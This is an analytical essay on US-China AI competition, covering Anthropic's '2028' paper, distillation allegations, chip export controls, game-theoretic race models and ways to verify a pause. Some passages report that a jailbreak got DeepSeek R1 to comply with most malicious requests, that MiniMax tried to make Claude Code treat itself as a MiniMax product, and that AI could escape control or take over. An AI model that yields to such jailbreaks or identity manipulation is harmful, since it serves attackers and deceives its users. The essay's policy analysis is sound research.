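Anthropic's *2028* paper asks governments to cut off Chinese developers' access to American chips and models, which one company can't do alone. It cites an analysis which found that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, would produce chips with only 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It argues that Chinese developers have talent, data and cheap energy but too little computing power, and that they stay within months of the Americans only by smuggling chips, renting them in other countries and distilling American models. The paper concludes that if the United States and its allies closed these routes, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead".

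The paper imagines two versions of 2028. In the first, governments have closed the routes, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for the abilities that American companies release in 2028. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, and their lead gives them leverage to bring Beijing into agreements. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster, sells cheap and adequate systems to poorer countries, and is an equal in cyberwarfare.

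Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. When an American government centre tried a common jailbreaking technique, which tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. If Chinese developers are less careful, refusing a customer who then turns to one of them could raise the risk. However, these figures are getting old, and Moonshot's decision in October to weaken its model's hacking ability suggests that at least one Chinese developer now takes some of these risks seriously.

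Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes seven of the paper's assumptions in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He begins with the timeline. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and now his company's paper is about 2028. Ding jokes that such AI is always two years away. The delay is smaller than he suggests, because the paper expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028, which could still mean 2027. AI agents also do a growing share of AI research, so forecasts of fast progress are harder to dismiss than when he first heard them in 2017.

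Ding's argument about how technologies spread is better. Anthropic writes that a government could field a new military ability "in weeks, not years", but Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and finds that they take far longer. Electricity changed armies over decades, mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, a 12-month lead is worth little, and the long-term drawbacks of chip controls matter more. For example, the controls may encourage China to build a chip industry that later controls cannot affect.

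He is probably right about factories and most of what armies do. Hacking is the exception, because a model that finds flaws in software is useful on the day it is finished, as Mythos was. Ding partly accepts this. He sees "some validity" in the claim that Beijing would have had first access to a Chinese Mythos, because Chinese regulations may require developers to report software flaws to the government. It is unclear whom the regulations cover. But he isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

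He also does not believe that China would overtake the United States in using AI if the models were equally good. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, which suggests they would be slow to adopt AI as well. He thinks the paper offers a false choice between democratic and authoritarian AI, because the two countries' technologies are mixed. For instance, the American start-up Perplexity lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

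The most important objection here is Ding's doubt that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer. He cites a race model in which adding competitors sometimes lowers the danger. He also thinks tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants, particularly if the United States and China ever need to verify an agreement through the chips themselves. He accepts that the controls might still be worth it, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge the tradeoff. Anthropic expects a large lead to make talks with China more productive. It might, but a government that is far behind may also refuse any agreement that would keep it in second place.

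### Distillation

American companies had complained about distillation for some time before the NSA, CISA and FBI detailed the charge on September 8, 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI.

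The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also sent requests through "transfer stations", grey-market services that hide a customer's location. When an American developer blocked one route, automated systems switched to another. MiniMax also tried to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to treat itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies recommend that developers watch for new accounts with immediate heavy use, share information about suspects and subtly alter the answers those suspects receive. Altered answers could spoil a rival's training data, but they could also mislead a wrongly suspected customer.

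Some details in the advisory can't be right. It accuses DeepSeek of using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, in which case the agencies only have the dates wrong. The general charge is more believable than these details. The *2028* paper cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that China's AI companies depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut.

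China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique through which models learn from each other. It accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies distil Chinese models too, and complained that some American companies put broad geographical restrictions and other unfair terms in their user agreements. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

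The ministry is right that distillation is common, as the American agencies acknowledge. The agencies object to how the Chinese companies got access. An American company that distils a Chinese model released for anyone to use isn't doing the same thing as a Chinese company that opens accounts under false names. But breaking a company's terms of use isn't necessarily a crime. Anthropic asks for legislation to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that current law leaves some doubt. Ding adds that Anthropic is in an awkward position to lead this campaign because it agreed to pay $1.5 billion over claims that it had pirated books.

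Distillation is also cheap. Even at Anthropic's price for Mythos, 10 billion tokens of output would cost only $1.25 million. Raising prices therefore wouldn't stop it, and most of the revenue Anthropic gave up under its ownership rule probably came from ordinary customers.

On the day of the advisory, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). This is too simple, since a company can distil one ability and develop another itself. But a developer that relies mainly on copying needs somebody to copy, so if distillation is the core of Chinese development, China would find it hard to overtake an American industry that slowed down. People who stress how much China copies therefore have less reason to fear a pause.

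### Selling chips to China

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei mocked the claim that America wins if the world runs on its technology. He compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that an American company had made the casings. The comparison makes his point well, but it exaggerates the danger of a single sale. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a chip is not ready to use as a weapon, and the same chip that can train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software. China also already has capable AI models.

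Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argued for selling chips to China on the grounds that the United States benefits when developers everywhere build on American chips and software. He said a ban would give Huawei the Chinese market, and that Huawei could spend the revenue on better chips and eventually compete abroad. There is some evidence for this worry. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that in September DeepSeek announced it was working with Huawei on software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, which would make it easier for Chinese developers to stop using Nvidia's chips.

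Selling chips to China can't keep it dependent on Nvidia if Beijing refuses to become dependent, and Beijing has its own reasons for wanting independence. Its main programmes to build a chip industry began years before the American controls. When Washington did allow sales, China largely declined to take the chips, and about 600,000 of them were stuck in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

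American policy has changed direction several times. The United States imposed sweeping restrictions in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not its best. The rule that followed in January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption that the government would refuse a licence with a case-by-case review. To qualify, exporters have to meet these conditions:

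- The chip must fall below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth.
- Shipments to China can't exceed half the number of the same chips sold for use in the United States.
- The sale mustn't delay any American customer's order.
- An independent American laboratory has to test each shipment.
- The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely.

The US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits. But until November, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips in countries such as Singapore, because the controls covered chip sales but not remote use.

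National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more computing power than roughly 760 H200s provide, far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model. They also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government fears that middlemen will divert them, though the rule excludes many sales to American companies there.

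On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, had announced that the company was no longer shipping chips of the H200's generation to China, even though it was licensed to. She gave no reason, but according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, Huang had resigned a week earlier after revelations of a relationship with a woman suspected of spying for China. The sales had brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. Relative to company size, Anthropic's ownership rule was the larger sacrifice.

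The new rule on remote access could cost Nvidia more. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress replied that it would not affect total revenue, because so many other customers were waiting for chips. If she is right, refusing China costs Nvidia little while the shortage lasts. But many of the chips will then go to American data centres, which extends the American lead without reducing the computing power used for frontier AI.

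The replacement effect is also lower for chips than for access to a model, because Huawei can't come close to making up for the loss of Nvidia's chips. The main weakness of refusing to sell chips is smuggling. In March, American prosecutors charged three people with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, including servers full of Nvidia chips. Nvidia has built optional software for customers that can show which country a chip is in, but it opposes a bill that would make such checks compulsory. Its opposition is hard to reconcile with its case for selling, because reliable tracking would make legal sales safer.

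### How large the lead is

If the controls work, American models should be further ahead than they would be without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without controls, but several organizations have estimated the actual gap. Epoch AI, a research organization, measures how long Chinese models take to match the level of earlier American ones on an index that combines many tests. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a figure from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and Inc. Russia reports an assessment of one DeepSeek model by the US standards institute. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) covers an analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence. Ahmed (2026) collected the most recent estimates at the end of November in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall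 behind*.

| Estimate | Date or period | How far Chinese models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Seven months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford's AI Index, in Caixin Global | April 2026 | 2.7% |
| US standards institute, in Inc. Russia | April 2026 | About eight months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | October 2026 | 3% on one test, down from about 15% earlier in the year |
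| Ahmed | Late November 2026 | Three to six months, perhaps rising to nine |

China looks much closer when the gap is measured in percentages than in months. Bloomberg Intelligence relied on LiveBench, a test on which the best models bunch together near the top. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. On another index that Ahmed cites, the scores are 65 and 47, a gap of 28%. Even LiveBench doesn't show parity, since only three of its top 15 models were Chinese. Months are the more useful measure because the purpose of a lead is to gain time.

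Ahmed gives Epoch's latest figure for the US lead over China as six to seven months. That is about the same as Epoch's average for 2023 to 2025, so four years of chip controls have not produced a steadily growing lead. The controls may still have helped, since China might have caught up without them. Anthropic calls them "incredibly successful" and attributes the small gap to smuggling, rented chips and distillation. The problem with this argument is that a growing gap would count as evidence that the controls work, while a small gap would count only as a reason for governments to tighten them, not as evidence against them.

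Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The same article describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models which suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Companies would be unlikely to go to that trouble if Huawei's chips were good enough. So access to American chips does seem to matter, but the controls before November leaked badly, and the new rule is the first real test of tighter ones.

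A lead of 12 to 24 months is an ambitious goal for controls. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind at the start of December 2026. For the gap to reach 12 months by the end of 2028, controls would have to limit China to 20 months' worth of American progress in 25 months, or four-fifths of the American pace. That seems achievable. For the gap to reach 24 months, they would have to limit China to eight months' worth of progress in the same time, or about a third of the American pace. Even very effective controls might not do that, especially if Chinese developers get better at using AI to do research.

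### What the lead is for

Amodei connects the lead to safety. In his September essay on pacing, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. If every American developer copied Anthropic's six-week delay, it would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. A delay by one company uses up none of the lead as long as another American company is just as advanced.

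His limit assumes that China would keep up its present speed during an American slowdown. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that some Chinese ability is homegrown while some comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models for research. If American developers stopped for a year with a seven-month lead, and China carried on at the earlier American pace, it would catch up after seven months. If half its progress depended on new American models, it would need 14 months and would still be behind when the year ended. Nobody knows the true share, but measures against distillation could make the lead last longer by reducing what China can copy from existing models during a pause.

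A longer lead improves safety only if the country that holds it eventually uses it to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how big a lead would be enough to slow down. None had a clear answer. She thinks the fear of China is no longer based on evidence about frontier models. When people find that China is behind on benchmarks, they point to its talent or its electricity supply instead. Yet of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, and extra electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips.

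Her criticism also applies to Anthropic. The *2028* paper recommends closing loopholes in the chip controls, deterring distillation and promoting American AI abroad, but none of these recommendations covers when to slow down. Amodei later writes that the lead should give democracies room to pace themselves, but he also wants to keep it as large as possible, so there is always a reason to extend it before slowing down. American developers could answer Qian by stating in advance how large a lead would be enough for them to slow down. For example, they might promise to spend three months on safety work once independent estimates put the lead at nine months, the upper end of what Ahmed reports.

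## The argument that the same stakes call for cooperation

An uncontrolled AI system would endanger people everywhere, so the Chinese and American governments each have a selfish reason to help the other avoid losing control of one, even if they neither like nor trust each other. Advocates of cooperation conclude that such extreme stakes call for working with rivals, although advocates of a national lead cite the same stakes as a reason to hold rivals back.

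Hostile measures can also make a rival less careful. If China's leaders believe that losing the race would leave them at America's mercy, they may tell their developers to skip tests in order to catch up. American developers would then feel they had less time for their own tests. Chip controls could therefore raise the risk of catastrophe, even though their supporters expect them to lower it.

Both governments want to avoid an AI takeover and to keep terrorists from making bioweapons, but a government that uses AI to suppress dissent wants that result. The argument for cooperation is therefore much stronger for loss of control than for the concern about authoritarian power raised in Anthropic's *2028* paper.

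### Lead and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the mathematical version of the argument about hostility. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

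A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins safely, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader chooses a safety level *s*. The trailing team can respond in two ways:

- It can stay behind. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the trailing team expects *s* × (1 − enmity).
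- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − lead. It then expects about *s* − lead.

The trailing team has no reason to overtake if *s* × (1 − enmity) is at least *s* − lead, which is the same as saying that *s* × enmity is no more than the lead. This gives the result that Armstrong and colleagues report:

leader's highest sustainable safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

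If the leader were any more careful, the trailing team would gain by cutting corners to win.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |

In the first case, the trailing team expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it stays behind or overtakes, so it has no reason to cut corners on safety. Halving enmity to 0.25 doubles the leader's safety. In the third case, a measure such as chip controls widens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but angers the rival, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.9. A disaster becomes more likely despite the larger lead.

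If enmity had risen only to 0.6, the same measure would have raised safety to 0.5. At 0.75, safety would not have changed, because enmity would have grown by half, as the lead did. Both camps can therefore use the model to support their case, and they disagree about whether a given measure increases the lead or enmity by the larger proportion. For example, controls that stretched a seven-month lead to 12 months would widen it by about 70%. If the lead in the model is proportional to months, the controls would make the race safer unless they raised enmity by more than that.

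The initial level of enmity also matters, because the model caps enmity at 1. If it starts at 0.9, it can rise by only a ninth, so almost any measure that noticeably widens the lead will help, whereas from 0.3 it could more than triple. The case for chip controls is therefore stronger if the two governments already regard each other's success as close to a disaster. Several organizations estimate the lead in months, but nobody has measured enmity between governments, so a government could easily give the lead too much weight.

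Measuring the lead may do harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know how capable everyone is, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. Suppose there are two teams with enmity of 0.5, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. By the paper's formulas, the average chance of disaster is 42% if both teams know both capabilities, but zero if neither team knows even its own. This is a problem for advocates of inspections, though inspectors could confirm that a country is respecting a limit without revealing how capable its models are.

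Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams into joint projects. Their model doesn't include a binding agreement, although they note that teams on better terms might make one and so avoid a race to the bottom. The model also leaves out how much worse extinction would be than losing to a rival. A team with enmity of 1 regards the two outcomes as equally bad, which is hard to believe of any government that understands the danger.

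### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a government shouldn't race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), even if it cares only about its own country. AGI means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. Supporters of racing expect it to give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to dominate the world.

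Proponents of cooperation first argue that racing increases several dangers, and that better alignment research would remove only one of them. Even if AGI obeyed its owners, they could use it to seize power, or a country about to lose the race might start a war to avoid losing. Competition could also push people to hand over one decision after another to AI until they no longer had any real control. Nuclear deterrence might weaken too. If AI could locate submarines and missiles, a country might think it could destroy all of its enemy's in a first strike, and the enemy would have more reason to launch at an ambiguous warning.

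They also argue that racing undermines safety research. A test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that those models can do some of the research. That is a good reply for technical work, but advanced models do much less to speed up a treaty or a change in the law, which depend on people reaching agreement.

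Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that leading in AI would let a country dominate its rivals. They argue that being one generation ahead may not be enough, and that a rival can steal model weights, distil the leader's models or attack its data centres. Rapid self-improvement might produce a much larger lead, but it would also make the AI harder to control. The point about control is the most convincing, because a country that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage.

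Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider two alternatives. The first is a deterrence plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which countries threaten to sabotage any rival project that aims at superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about this plan, because sabotage can't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, and if data centres became secure against hackers and saboteurs, only missiles would be left as a threat. They prefer the second alternative, cooperation with shared rules, ways to check compliance and penalties for cheating, but admit that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to work.

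Four payoff tables summarize the argument, each changing one number. They are combined here to show the payoffs to one country. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the harms of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
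| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. The last row is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each country does better by holding back if the other does (a payoff of 5 rather than 3), but by racing if the other races (1 rather than 0).

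In the third row, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other country races. Restraint becomes attractive only in the last step, which raises the payoff for cooperation from 3 to 5, and a government that doubts cooperation will work has no reason to accept that increase. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made a stronger argument. They account for added danger only when both countries race, but a country that races alone could also lose control of its AI. Counting that danger could bring the payoff for racing alone below 3, even if cooperation brought no extra benefits.

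They also argue that racing can be self-fulfilling because it convinces rivals that they have to race. In 2025 they thought no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights. This evidence is now dated, and even in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But much of the pressure still comes from what each side expects the other to do. thezvi criticizes Amodei on similar grounds for saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless.

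### When a pause serves a country's own interest

The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how the risk to a lone racer changes the game. Suppose a country gains 1 if it builds superintelligence safely, loses *D* if the AI causes a catastrophe, and gets 0 if nobody builds it. If its rival pauses, racing is worth less than pausing when:

risk of catastrophe > 1 ÷ (1 + *D*)

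If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of it is enough to make a mutual pause stable. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. How much a country would hate to lose matters only when its rival might race. It doesn't affect the threshold for a stable pause, because a country can't lose to a rival that has paused.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more detailed model in which two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A pausing country can still win, but it takes every precaution, which slows it down and removes the risk. To a country, its own safe win is worth 1, and its rival's safe win is worth 1 minus the "winner's advantage", which plays the same role as enmity. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow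 a catastrophe to be much worse than losing.

The table applies their formulas to two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest. It uses 0.1 for technological uncertainty, the lower of the two values in their charts. At that value, a country that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The payoffs are again those of one country, and the harm from a catastrophe is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

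| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

At a cost of 1, a country gains by breaking a mutual pause, because its payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.57. At a cost of 5, breaking the pause would lower its payoff from 0.50 to 0.08, so neither country has a reason to break it, though each would still race if it expected the other to. At a cost of 10, each country does better by pausing, whatever the other does.

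Each country therefore has two thresholds. Above the lower one, it will pause if its rival also pauses. Above the higher one, it will pause even if its rival races. With the same assumptions, the thresholds are:

| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with a lead of 0.2 | At any cost | 1.4 |
| Trailing country | 3.6 | 16.4 |

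Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "strategic worlds":

- **Preemption:** both countries race.
- **Trust:** a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so each country's choice depends on what it expects of the other.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the trailing country races to overtake it.
- **Safe Harmony:** both countries pause, and no other outcome is stable.

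In this model, a lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the trailing country less willing, because a country that is behind gains more from a shortcut. If both rate the harm of a catastrophe at 2, equal countries are in the Trust world and could agree to pause, but a lead of 0.2 puts them in Subversion. If both rate the harm at 5, the same lead moves them from Trust to Safe Harmony. Whether a lead helps an agreement therefore depends on how seriously the trailing country takes the danger. Anthropic expects a long lead to help safety talks with China, but in the model it makes a mutual pause more secure only if China already considers a catastrophe several times as bad as a safe win is good.

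Lowering the winner's advantage also helps, and a credible promise to share the benefits of AI with the loser might do this. If the advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the cost at which equal countries can sustain a mutual pause drops from 1.6 to 0.8.

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk as a reasonable figure in view of several surveys of AI researchers, rather than taking it directly from one. Between 38% and 51% of researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. An earlier survey put the combined chance of bad and extremely bad outcomes at 31%. None of these figures is an estimate of how much racing adds to the danger, which is the quantity used in the model. A mutual pause between equals becomes stable at a cost of 1.6 if that added risk is 15%, 2.9 if it is 5%, and 0.6 if it is 30%.

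The assumption that a pause removes all risk is also too generous, but correcting it changes little. If pausing left a 5% risk and racing still carried 15%, the threshold would rise only from 1.6 to about 2.0. Extinction is surely more than twice as bad as a safe win is good, so the basic result still holds.

Roussel and colleagues are less persuasive when they argue that governments increasingly see the danger. Their evidence includes American opinion polls, open letters, Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the creation of government safety institutes. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The polls also provide little evidence about China, which matters because the trailing country has the higher threshold. Two of the authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. That is a reason to treat their reading of political trends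 with care, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

### Disagreement and bad faith

A mutual pause can fail because governments disagree about the risk. Suppose one government rates the harm from a catastrophe at 5 and the other rates it at 1. The second will race whatever the first does. The first then gets a payoff of −0.33 by racing and −0.43 by pausing, so it races too. One sceptical government is enough to end the pause, and Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax".

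Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, stress that the risk has to be common knowledge, meaning that each government sees the danger and knows that the other sees it. Otherwise a government that wants to pause may race because it thinks its rival is unconcerned. They find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of getting it first, although countries may still race. Their model assumes that both countries view the risk the same way, so it probably makes agreement look easier than it is. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that risks which accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation over time.

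A pause may also reward cheating, since a country that secretly continues development could overtake one that stops. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance raising a version of this objection. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

The damage from cheating on a pause depends on how much work the cheater can hide. If American developers stopped completely with a seven-month lead, and China secretly continued at a tenth of its earlier pace, China would need almost six years to catch up. A pause can therefore work despite a little cheating, but the honest country has to be confident that it would notice a large secret programme.

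### What inspectors could find

AI chips are the easiest thing to count. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task into tracking new chips, monitoring those that countries declare, and finding hidden ones, and they are optimistic about the first two. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and one makes the most advanced manufacturing machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If monitoring there failed, inspectors could cut off the power.

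Existing chips are harder to find. Of the 20.2 million AI chips made so far, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think better tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can help find AI chips if they are together in large data centres. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power) draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. One automated classifier spotted every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s needs about as much cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. If a government tries to hide a site, inspectors can't rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although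 hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

How much this matters depends on what the agreement prohibits. Proposals for international agreements limit the total computing used to train a model to anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would exceed the lowest limit in about three days but would need almost eight years to exceed the highest. A site with 100,000 would exceed the highest in nine or ten months. A generous limit is therefore much easier to enforce than a strict one, but it would also allow more dangerous models, especially as better algorithms reduce the computing that a given ability requires.

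A limit on building very large data centres would be even easier to check. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, an August 2026 blog post, proposes that the United States and China cap how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Countries would declare their large sites, account for their chips and accept inspections, much as they do with nuclear materials. Satellites can reliably detect sites that draw as little as 10 megawatts, one-hundredth of the power of a one-gigawatt site. The cap would slow progress rather than stop it, because developers could still improve their models on the chips they already have.

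Research is much harder to police. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic advances in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Learning which ideas work at a large scale takes far more computing, which is easier to detect.

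Scher lists 28 possible ways to check or encourage compliance. Several rely on people rather than satellites, because perhaps only tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills. A government could pay whistleblowers, offer their families asylum, and station inspectors inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. The treaty that bans chemical weapons also lets countries demand surprise inspections, though none has ever done so.

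Scher guesses that a ban would cut research on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative, and it applies better to private researchers than to a secret state project, whose staff would be breaking an agreement on their own government's orders. AI agents could also replace many of the people who might otherwise reveal such a project. The agents are easy to copy and hard to find, but inspectors can monitor them closely without raising the privacy objections that monitoring people would.

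Other methods could check what declared chips are doing. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), suggest that patterns in electricity use may show whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that this won't work if other computing that uses a lot of power runs in the same building. They also want AI data centres kept away from sensitive military sites, where inspectors might learn secrets. A country that expects to sign an agreement could prepare now by building separate data centres for AI.

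This research supports a fairly modest agreement. Countries could probably verify a cap on very large data centres or training runs, but not a complete ban on improving AI. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and political obstacles, which might prevent an agreement long before the technical limits matter. They also don't cover how countries should respond when they catch a cheater.

### Safety work that rivals can share

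Rivals can cooperate on some research without a treaty. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. The United States also benefited, because a stolen or accidentally launched Soviet bomb could have killed Americans. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how to build a better weapon.

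Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for similar opportunities in AI. They consider four ways in which cooperation could go wrong:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help a rival catch up.
- It could reveal secrets.
- It could give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

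Some safety research also improves capability. Training a model on human feedback, for instance, makes it more useful as well as better behaved.

Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols one of the safer areas for cooperation. Countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, when a developer should report one, or what a safety framework should contain. These agreements would mostly record what both sides already know, so neither would learn much about the other's models. The main danger is that governments or companies will push for standards that suit their own industries.

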